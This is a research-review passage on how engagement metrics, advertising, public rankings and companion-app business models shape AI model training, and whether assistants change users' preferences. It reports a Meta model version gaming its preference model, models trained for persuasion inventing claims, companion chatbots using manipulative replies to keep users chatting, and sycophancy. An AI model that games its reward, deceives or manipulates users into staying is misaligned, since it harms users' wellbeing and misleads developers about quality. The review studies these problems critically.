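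They measured engagement by breadth, the average share of days on which people used the product, and depth, the average amount of use among those who used it at all. They tested each new version in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of users on the new model and another 10% on the current one.

Nobody can train a model directly on what people will do next week, so the team had trained annotators compare answers by how engaging they were. A preference model fitted to their choices supplied the main reward. Nobody asked the annotators which answer would do the user more good.

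The table shows how engagement changed with each version released after the launch. The last two columns show how often a preference model favoured the new version's answers over the old one's, first on prompts from users and then on prompts from Meta's internal testers:

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred (users) | Preferred (internal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
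| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

One model had the largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, and another had the largest gain in depth, 19.4%. Six of the eight versions improved on both measures, although a few of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

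Depth can also be misleading when reported without breadth. It would rise if light users quit, much as average wellbeing can rise when unhappy users stop answering surveys. That probably didn't happen at Meta, because breadth rose along with depth in the versions with the largest gains.

The preference model favoured V12's answers to users' prompts 70.7% of the time, the highest figure of all, yet people used V12 slightly less than the version before. On internal prompts, its answers won only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had learned to score well with the preference model in ways that didn't please people. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two rates, as a warning.

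Their own results support the second warning better than the first. V11 and V14 both went above 65% on users' prompts and were among the most successful versions. The gap between the two rates was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version.

The team also found four biases in the user reactions it had trained models to predict. People often skip the thumbs-up when an assistant asks a clarifying question, then give one to the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on their ratings learns to favour long answers over questions. Such a model would rate answer B lower for asking the woman what she hopes will happen. People also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the assistant is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the ratings reward flattery.

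The other two biases come from the context of an answer. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs greatly between, say, romantic role-play and image requests, so a model can predict ratings from the kind of conversation, ignoring the quality of the answer. It can also rely too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and so could predict a high rating for a poor answer that follows ten good ones.

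Because of these biases and the V12 failure, Meta used predicted reactions only to help choose sample answers for training, and did not use them directly in reinforcement learning.

This is some evidence that commercial pressure can correct itself. A team that only wanted engagement still found a reason not to reward a flattering goodbye, because a model could exploit the signals without becoming more engaging. If flattery had reliably brought people back, the team would have had no commercial reason to avoid it.

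Users probably welcomed many of the changes, and these did not require the model to exploit anyone. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between V2 and V8, and the team nearly eliminated English replies to Hindi speakers. Letting people ask their characters for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%.

Nie and colleagues mention wellbeing as one purpose of the product, but they report no measure of it. They included safety checks and tracked unnecessary refusals and moralising, but not loneliness, sleep, regret or time with friends. The 19.4% rise in depth could mean that people were enjoying themselves more, or that they found it hard to stop. The risk of users leaving is supposed to discipline the company, but a seven-day test is too short to pick up most of those departures.

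### Winning over an audience

Companies also compete over how well their assistants write for people other than the user. El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two sales pitches for a real product, two statements for a real political candidate or two posts about a real news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between the two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person had thought of the messages.

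The researchers told the models to stay truthful. They then had GPT-4o check new messages for claims that the source material didn't support. These are the results of the second method, in which a gain of 5 points means that the trained model beat the original in 55% of contests:

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
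| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In five of the six cases the model became both more successful and more deceptive. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention silicone, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language in the campaign statements also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen.

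The paper's abstract makes the results sound more dramatic than they are. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but those figures come from different training runs. The percentages are also relative increases on small numbers. Across the 1,024 products in the test, Llama's 14% rise amounts to about three or four more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where deception nearly tripled, but in the same task Llama became more honest and won more often.

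El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts. Misleading sales pitches and populism again became more common on average, but disinformation in the election statements did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. So training for an audience's approval doesn't always make a model less honest; the outcome depends on what that audience likes and fails to check.

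Real people, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56%). This shows that the sales gain was real, but not that deception caused it. Very few of the descriptions were deceptive, and most of the gain probably came from better writing. El and Zou point out that real customers may also know things that let them catch a false claim. A shop that sold watch cases on a false claim would soon learn of the problem if many were returned, but a candidate who wins votes with a false claim may face no similar correction.

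Companies that supply the models can also set limits. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election data when they tried to train GPT-4o mini on it, but they found no similar restriction for sales or social media.

### Tuning for a public ranking

A model's place in public rankings affects its maker's reputation, which in principle should reward quality. The best-known ranking is based on votes in Chatbot Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of its contests between January 2024 and April 2025 in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

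Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are all equally good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor who submits only one model gets no such advantage. Singh and colleagues add that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

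Companies also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models shared less than a third. When they trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of this data, raising its share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a test of Arena-style prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%.

That improvement might be good for users if the Arena's visitors want what most people want. There is reason to doubt this for family quarrels, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters clearly favoured the more agreeable answer when someone had made a mistaken claim about morality or relationships. A company that climbed the ranking by training its model to match this preference would gain a reputation for quality, but its model would be more sycophantic.

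Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, work at Cohere, which enters models in the Arena and had complained about how rarely visitors were shown them. They disclose this, and the data on private testing doesn't depend on their opinion of the ranking. They propose, among other remedies, publishing every score and limiting how many versions a company can test privately, perhaps to three. These changes would make the ranking fairer, but the top model would still be the one voters liked best in the moment.

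### When the user says goodbye

The commercial interest in keeping people on a product is easiest to see in companion apps, because users often say when they are leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 11–23% of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of them judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some claimed that the companion would suffer. A few described the companion physically holding the user back.

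| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the five commercial apps was 37%. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. It is also a wellness app, so its clean record may be due as much to its subject as to its legal form. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern either, since apps with ads had both the highest and the lowest rates of the five.

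De Freitas and colleagues write that some apps "actively exploit" the moment of farewell. Their audit shows that replies of this kind were common, but it can't establish whether anybody intended them. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters, and a language model playing a jealous boyfriend may beg someone to stay because jealous boyfriends do that in fiction. A company that measures only engagement would still have little reason to remove such replies.

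To find out whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 Americans chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then choose a farewell. The companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random, and people could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app:

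| Reply to the farewell | Time spent afterwards (seconds) | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 48 |
| Complaint about getting no answer | 55 | 60 |
| Plea not to leave, because it needs the user | 42 | 70 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 74 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer. Curiosity kept them reading after the hint, and anger made some write back after the cruder replies. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Three-quarters of those who sent another message repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

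The two columns are consistent with both accounts of competition. Customers would be more likely to quit over a companion that grabs their arm, so a company that wants to keep its customers should remove that tactic. The hint kept people longest and had no measurable effect on their intention to quit, although readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. If these intentions are a fair guide, competition will remove the crude tactics but leave the most effective one in place.

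These results may not be a fair guide, because reading one exchange from an invented app is very different from hearing "one more thing" every night for a month. The extra time was also short, averaging less than 90 seconds. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on much of a relationship. Nobody has shown that it still works on users who have already stayed longer because of it many times.

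### Advertising in ChatGPT

General-purpose assistants depended mainly on subscriptions and usage fees until OpenAI began showing ads to American adults on ChatGPT's Free and low-cost Go plans on 9 February 2026. By 11 August, it had also launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). People on the Free plan can opt out but then get fewer messages a day, and the more expensive plans have no ads.

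OpenAI says that ads are separate from answers and don't influence them, and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. It chooses ads by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views. OpenAI doesn't allow ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics, or in the accounts of people it believes are under 18. In March 2026 it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but gave no figures and didn't say what the metrics were.

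If OpenAI keeps these promises, a seller of meal kits can't buy a recommendation in an answer about dinner. But the promises don't cover the indirect influence advertising could have on training. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, the company can bill by the view or by the click, so its income depends partly on how much people use the free plans. It could therefore train a model that people return to more often, without letting any ad affect any answer.

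OpenAI's rule against ads in conversations on sensitive topics reduces the incentive to prolong them. A conversation about depression costs money to run and can't carry an ad, so prolonging it would earn nothing directly. OpenAI's examples of sensitive topics don't include family quarrels, and it isn't clear whether the woman's conversation would count.

Much less is public about how OpenAI uses its users' reactions in training. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or say how heavily it had weighted them. The statement about ads doesn't make this clear either, because "most helpful to you" could describe an assistant trained on expert judgement, users' ratings or both.

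Anthropic, by contrast, has said publicly that Claude will remain free of ads, according to the newsletter article *ChatGPT Begins Testing Ads While Keeping Answers Independent and Conversations Private*. Without ads, Anthropic earns no advertising income from longer conversations, but it still wants subscribers to renew. Outsiders know no more about the weight given to different goals in Claude's training than in ChatGPT's.

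### What the law covers

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

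An earlier draft of the law would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other ways of encouraging people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed this. The final law doesn't prohibit a company from training on engagement or a companion chatbot from telling an adult that it has one more thing to say.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.ai, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm, especially to children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to collect information for studies, so they don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

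The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. El and Zou think an invented claim, such as the one about the silicone watch case, could break this rule. The rule is harder to apply to manipulation that involves no false statement. To count as unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. An extra minute of chat would be very unlikely to meet this test, but months of lost sleep might.

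The law therefore does much more to address false statements and danger to children than to help adults who like their assistant and use it every evening, but are slowly becoming worse off.

### Comparing the incentives

Comparing companies that charge in different ways won't reveal much about how that affects training, because companies such as Flourish and PolyBuzz differ in too many other respects. Comparing ChatGPT users who see ads with those who don't can show whether people mind the ads. But if both groups talk to the same model, the comparison can't show whether advertising changed how OpenAI trained it.

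A better approach would be to extend the 20-assistant trial that could show whether approval predicts benefit. The researchers would already know how each version's users fared a year later. They could also assign each version's users, again at random, to be offered a paid subscription, shown ads or charged by use. They could then see which versions earned the most under each arrangement and whether those versions also served people best.

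If the versions that earned the most from subscriptions left people better off, while those that earned the most from ads left them worse off, that would be strong evidence that the business model matters. If the most profitable versions were bad for people under all three business models, banning ads would achieve little. Critics of commercial training would have much less to worry about if those versions were good for people under all three.

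Such a trial would show only what companies have a reason to do. To learn what they actually do, outsiders need to know which user signals a company trained each model on, how heavily it weighted them, and the results of its A/B tests. Companies have fair reasons to keep some of this from competitors, but they could give it to a regulator or an independent auditor in confidence. The FTC's power to order companies to provide information is suited to this.

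The most useful records would come from tests in which people used a new version more but reported more regret or worse relationships afterwards. At present, a company can avoid creating such records by never asking users about these outcomes. If companies had to ask, an auditor could count how often they released the new version despite such results.

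## Whether assistants change the preferences they learn from

If a company asked its users about regret a year later, they would have spent that year using its assistant. By then, the woman with the furious message might want different things from an assistant, and perhaps from her brother. The last of the four factual questions is whether assistants cause such changes. It matters most to people who think reflective preferences should take priority, because a later judgement isn't an improvement on an earlier one if the assistant has shaped it.

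Suppose comforting answers win 50% of users' votes one year and 57% the next. The rise could have several causes. Users may have had no settled view and responded differently because the rating screen changed. Months of comforting answers may have given them a taste for more. Different people may be voting, since the share also rises if users who dislike such answers stop giving feedback. Or users may always have liked being comforted by a chatbot and only now become willing to say so.

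Only the second explanation, a taste that grows with use, is a preference shift, and a company can't distinguish it from the others using its ordinary records. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could disempower users became more common in Claude's feedback data over time, but they couldn't tell why.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

One bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

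In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male students pairs of bets, one safer and one riskier, and asked which they would rather play. The students chose the safer bet about half the time. About an hour later, they saw the bets one by one and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare. The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

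Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downwards enough. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point, so the odds count for more.

The money in that experiment was imaginary. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated it in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people played with their own money. When players had chosen the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher in 185 of 229 cases (81%). The reversal also appeared, in the opposite direction, with bets that would lose money on average, so players weren't just naming high prices to keep gambling.

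After one experiment, Lichtenstein interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets all three times she asked. Yet he had priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550 points, and the safer one at 400 each time. When Lichtenstein asked if he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, he said that he was. Repeating the same question on another day would not have revealed the conflict, because he answered each question consistently. A developer who wants to know whether a user has a stable preference therefore has to ask about it in different ways as well as on different days.

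The same problem affects ratings of AI answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared the scores people gave to single answers with the choices people made between the same answers in pairs, and the two disagreed in 58% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, or from a coarse scale that gives two answers the same score, but a company would train a different assistant depending on whether it asked for scores or choices.

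Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect genuine preferences before combining them. Some raters have no opinion and answer to be cooperative, while others form an opinion on the spot. Still others have a real preference but take "helpful" to mean "kind" when the developer meant "informative", and consistency checks won't catch them. They accept that a preference formed on the spot can still be worth training on. For example, a rater who picks A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A.

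Removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but removing raters also changes whose votes count. If inconsistent raters come disproportionately from groups with different views about harm, some of the flips reflect the loss of their votes rather than a more reliable measurement.

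This means the woman may not have preferred answer A until she was asked to choose between two answers. If she chooses differently a month later, her assistant may have played no part in the change.

### A month with a warmer model

To show that repeated use changes people, researchers have to assign them assistants at random and follow them over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did this in spring 2025 with models that differed in how strongly their replies encouraged friendship with the user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

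The researchers made the models with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it processes text. They derived the vector from thousands of paired answers, one warm and personal and the other cool and formal. Adding it to Llama 3.1 70B made the model joke, claim feelings and show interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made the model distant. They used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They found that users couldn't easily change the model's manner by talking to it, although users can do so when the manner comes from written instructions.

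In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, sampled to match the population, signed up to talk to one version of the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed their feelings or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of those who began, 91% finished the month, and dropout didn't differ between versions. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

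This is how the warm versions (0.5 and 1) compared with the cool ones (−0.5 and −1):

| Rating out of 100 | Average difference | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
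| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Compared at the end only |

The difference in helpfulness could easily be due to chance. The warm versions' advantage in engagingness shrank because people found them less engaging with each session, by 0.17 points, and found the cool ones more engaging, by 0.19. A company that tested both kinds for only one session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold.

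Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to health. After a month, emotional health was the same with the warm and cool versions to within about 0.05 standard deviations, and social health didn't differ detectably. People who had discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but in addiction a person can crave something she hardly enjoys any more.

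The trial's results fit such a split. People who found the warm versions less engaging each week minded more when the conversations ended. If one underlying preference explained all the ratings, they should have minded less. Usefulness doesn't explain this, because people found the cool versions equally helpful. One session with a warm version had no detectable effect on people's intentions a month later, which suggests that the wanting takes repeated use to develop.

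A thumbs-up mostly records how much users like an assistant, whereas return visits and renewals are closer to measuring how much they want it. After a month, users liked the cool versions nearly as much as the warm ones, but they still wanted the warm ones more. Depending on which signals it used, a company could therefore conclude that users had lost much of their taste for warmth or that they needed it more than ever.

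The evidence for wanting is weaker than the evidence for liking. Feeling sad that something is ending is not quite the same as wanting to start it again, and most of the rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the model. The researchers also checked for wanting by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. 44% did, but on average the warm versions got no more goodbyes than the cool ones.

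Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. This figure means little on its own, because about a quarter of people would fall into that category if their ratings on each measure rose or fell at random. The randomised comparison is more informative. Roughly one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version, and one for every 11 who used a warm version to discuss their feelings.

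The same vector also made the model more sycophantic in the researchers' tests, so people may have become attached to being agreed with rather than to the model's warmth.

Four weeks is too short to show whether the sadness soon fades or grows for years, or whether people see less of their friends. The researchers also did not check whether participants who intended to seek out an AI companion did so. They paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so daily attendance does not show how much participants wanted to talk to the AI. Ten minutes a day is also far less than the heaviest users spend.

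For training, the biggest gap is that each participant rated only the version they had been given. Nobody tested whether a month of warmth had changed which of two new answers they would choose. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer to testing this. In that study, 110 people who already used AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their perceptions of it moved towards their perceptions of their own companions. People may carry expectations from one assistant to the next, but nobody had assigned the companions at random, and some people may see all chatbots in much the same way.

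### Whose scores should count

Even a developer who could perfectly measure how an assistant changes users' preferences wouldn't know from that alone what to do about it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses a mathematical framework to show why.

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities that each action leads from one situation to another, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ (theta), which covers anything that affects how she judges what happens, including her beliefs and moods. The probabilities then take the form

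T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The transition probability is the chance that action *a* moves the world from situation *s* to *s′* and the person's preferences from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, so one conversation can have several scores. When no single way of behaving is best under every reward function, somebody has to decide which function to use.

Suppose the woman at first scores a comforting assistant 4 and a challenging one 7. After a month with either, she scores the comforting one 9 and the challenging one 7. A company has to give her one of them for a year. Assume that her preferences wouldn't have changed without an assistant, and that both her earlier and later selves would score having no assistant at 5. The framework includes eight candidate objectives, which lead to these choices:

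| Objective | Whose scores count | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Her first self's, all year | Challenging, 84 to 48 |
| Final reward | Her last self's, for the whole year | Comforting, 108 to 84 |
| Real-time reward | Each month's self, for that month | Comforting, 103 to 84 |
| Myopic reward | Her present self's, one month ahead | Challenging at first |
| Natural shifts reward | The self she would have been without an assistant | Challenging, 84 to 48 |
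| Constrained real-time reward | Each month's self, but the assistant must not alter how she changes | Neither |
| Privileged reward | Whichever self the developer thinks is right | Up to the developer |
| ParetoUD | Every self must score it at least as high as no assistant | Challenging |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight have flaws. Under initial reward, the assistant would keep acting on the woman's first-day opinions even if she had learned something during the month. Initial reward can also make a user miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served only his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

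Constrained real-time reward prevents all influence, but here it does so by giving her no assistant. ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, looks attractive because no version of her is worse off. But the result depends heavily on her later self scoring no assistant at 5. If that score were 8, neither assistant would qualify.

Real-time reward also adds the 4 from one self to the 9s from another as if both used the same scale. A preference model doesn't justify that assumption, since only the differences between its scores have meaning. Her first self prefers the challenging assistant by 3 points and her later self prefers the comforting one by 2, but the ratings provide no way to compare those gaps.

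In this example the company has no reason to change her, because she changes no matter which assistant she gets. Suppose instead that only the comforting assistant changes her. A company that counts final scores gets 9 a month by changing her and 7 by leaving her unchanged. With real-time scores, the comforting assistant trails 13 to 14 after two months but leads 22 to 21 after three. Carroll and colleagues describe a starker case in which an assistant can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. His original self scores the first push at −100, but his new self scores each later one at +100, so from the third step on, influencing him gives a higher total than leaving him alone.

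Training on single conversations keeps a model from learning a month-long strategy, but such a short period favours tricks that work at once and do damage later, such as clickbait. If the company then chooses between finished models by how many users are still there three months later, it is selecting over that longer period, whether or not anyone intended the result.

### Assistants that keep learning about one person

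The choice of self matters more when an assistant keeps adapting to each user. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that keeps a written memory of what each person likes. When the memory doesn't show what to do, the system asks the user before acting. If the user corrects it afterward, it updates the memory. In the paper's example, the system learns that Kate likes Coke. She then tells it that she prefers tea when sleepy, and later her taste changes to coffee.

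There is a proof that corrections are essential when a user's tastes change. If a user's preferences change five times in 1,000 tasks, and the instructions are otherwise clear, an agent that updates after its first error following each change makes about five mistakes. An agent that never accepts corrections keeps making mistakes on a constant share of the tasks. Asking questions helps when instructions are ambiguous. Two well-chosen questions with four possible answers each cut the chance of error to about one in sixteen.

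This is an improvement over an assistant that holds Kate to her first answer. However, the proof does not account for what causes her tastes to change. The agent counts as correct whenever it matches what she currently wants, so an agent that had talked her into coffee would score as well as one that had noticed the change. That hardly matters for drinks, but it matters more if the woman's assistant encourages her to see her brother as an enemy and then records that she dislikes being asked to consider his side. The record will be accurate, but the assistant will have helped cause the dislike.

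### Opinions, and loops across a population

Assistants can also influence what people think about the world, and writing help may do this without any argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

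The posts alone would be weak evidence, because people may accept a suggested sentence to save typing. The survey suggests that their opinions moved too, though people who have just defended a position in writing may want their answers to appear consistent with it. The researchers used technology from the GPT-3 era and ran the survey straight after the task, so the result doesn't show how long the change lasted or how large it would be today. The result is still a reason for caution about drafting personal messages. If an assistant writes that the brother "has never respected" her, the woman may believe it more after she has edited the sentence and put her name to it.

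Small changes in users' preferences could accumulate if companies train on the opinions and tastes that their assistants have influenced. This requires both that users adapt to what they see and that training exaggerates the majority's taste. Suppose 70% of users prefer answers like A, and the training pressure from the first section's example (τ = 0.5) leads the assistant to give such answers 84% of the time. In each round, users' preferences move a tenth of the way towards the mix of answers they see, and the company trains a fresh model on the new preferences. After ten rounds, 84% of users prefer A and the assistant gives it 97% of the time. If training had only matched users' preferences, the assistant would have given A 70% of the time and preferences would not have changed.

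The self-reinforcing loop also requires people to want more of what they get. If they tire of it, their preferences move back towards an even split. Kirk and colleagues' results are mixed. Liking for the warm versions declined, but people who had used them had a stronger intention to seek companionship. On this evidence, training on return visits is more likely to create such a loop than training on regular users' ratings of how much they enjoyed a conversation.

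Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, by about one point per year of release on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was as warm as the researchers' own model at a setting of about 0.3, not far from the 0.5 that people found most appealing. Changes in users' tastes may not have caused this trend, since developers may have been catching up with what people wanted all along.

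### When a change is learning

A change of preference can be good for someone. Suppose that after three months the woman prefers answers like A. Perhaps she tried the challenging kind, found that she had already thought of everything it raised, and realised that what she lacked was the confidence to act. Or perhaps her assistant kept telling her that people who questioned her were jealous, which would have produced the same ratings.

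*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four criteria that might separate the two stories. One is whether the system had an incentive to influence the user, meaning that doing so would have raised its reward in training. This criterion identifies risky training methods, but both stories meet it because the user ends up giving higher ratings in each.

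Another is intent, which for a machine means roughly that its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning about how its influence serves an objective. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users come closer to this than a model that flatters everybody, because they gave harmful advice selectively. But researchers don't agree on how to detect a plan inside a model, and harmful influence is just as bad for the user when it is accidental.

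Covertness is a more useful test here. If a user doesn't know how the assistant is influencing her, she can't consent to the influence or resist it. A company could tell her that her assistant calls most users' critics jealous, then see whether she still trusts what it says about her own critics. If she had learned from experience that she needed confidence, the disclosure would give her no reason to change her mind. But developers often don't know how their systems influence people, so they may have nothing accurate to disclose.

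The last criterion is harm, which has to be measured against a baseline. If the baseline is the user's state on the first day, every change would count as harm, including the good ones. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss comparing her with how she would have developed without the system. That is fairer, but it is hard to estimate, and her natural development might have been bad. Harm also doesn't always determine whether an influence is manipulative, since people sometimes call a benign influence manipulative because it bypassed someone's judgement.

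Those who defend users' own choices will care most about whether the influence was covert, and those who start from wellbeing will care most about whether it did harm. People who favour reflective preferences will find the change harder to judge, because the obvious test is whether the user endorses it afterwards, and an effective manipulator could arrange that. It helps to ask her beforehand too. If she would accept the change both before and after it, knowing how it came about, it is hard to see what is wrong with it. If her answers differ, the developer can at least check whether the later one relies on a falsehood, such as the belief that her friends are jealous.

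### Detecting a shift in real use

The usual A/B test can't reliably detect a preference shift, because each version gives different answers. If ratings rise, the answers may have improved or users' preferences may have changed. To separate these two causes, a company has to keep the answers fixed.

A study could show volunteers 40 pairs of answers to other people's personal problems, one comforting and one challenging, and ask which answer in each pair they prefer. It would then randomly assign the volunteers to use a comforting assistant, a challenging one, or no AI for such problems for three months. The last group would show how preferences change without an assistant. Afterwards, all the volunteers would judge the same pairs and some new ones, without knowing which assistant the answers resembled.

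The design also has to address other explanations for a change. Half of each group would skip the first round of judgements, to show whether being asked had created a preference. The researchers would collect both scores and choices, since the two can conflict. They would pay everyone to take part in the final round, including people who had stopped using their assistant, so that a change in who responds wouldn't be mistaken for a change in preferences. They would also let people choose in private which assistant to keep for another month. If the comforting group's stated opinions had changed but their private choices hadn't, they had probably only become more willing to say what they liked.

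Suppose that 40% of choices in every group favour the comforting answers at the start. Three months later, the figure is 55% in the comforting group, 42% in the challenging group and 45% in the group without an assistant. Five points of the comforting group's 15-point rise would have happened anyway, and its assistant caused the other ten. With about 400 people in each group and one choice counted per person, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. To detect a two-point difference, they would need nearly 10,000 people in each group.

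The company could then swap the two assistants for a month and repeat the test. If the ten-point difference disappeared, people had merely got used to a style. If it lasted, the company would also need to find out why by telling people how their assistant had behaved and correcting any false beliefs it had encouraged. Until then, the company couldn't treat long-standing users' higher ratings as independent evidence that the comforting assistant served them better.
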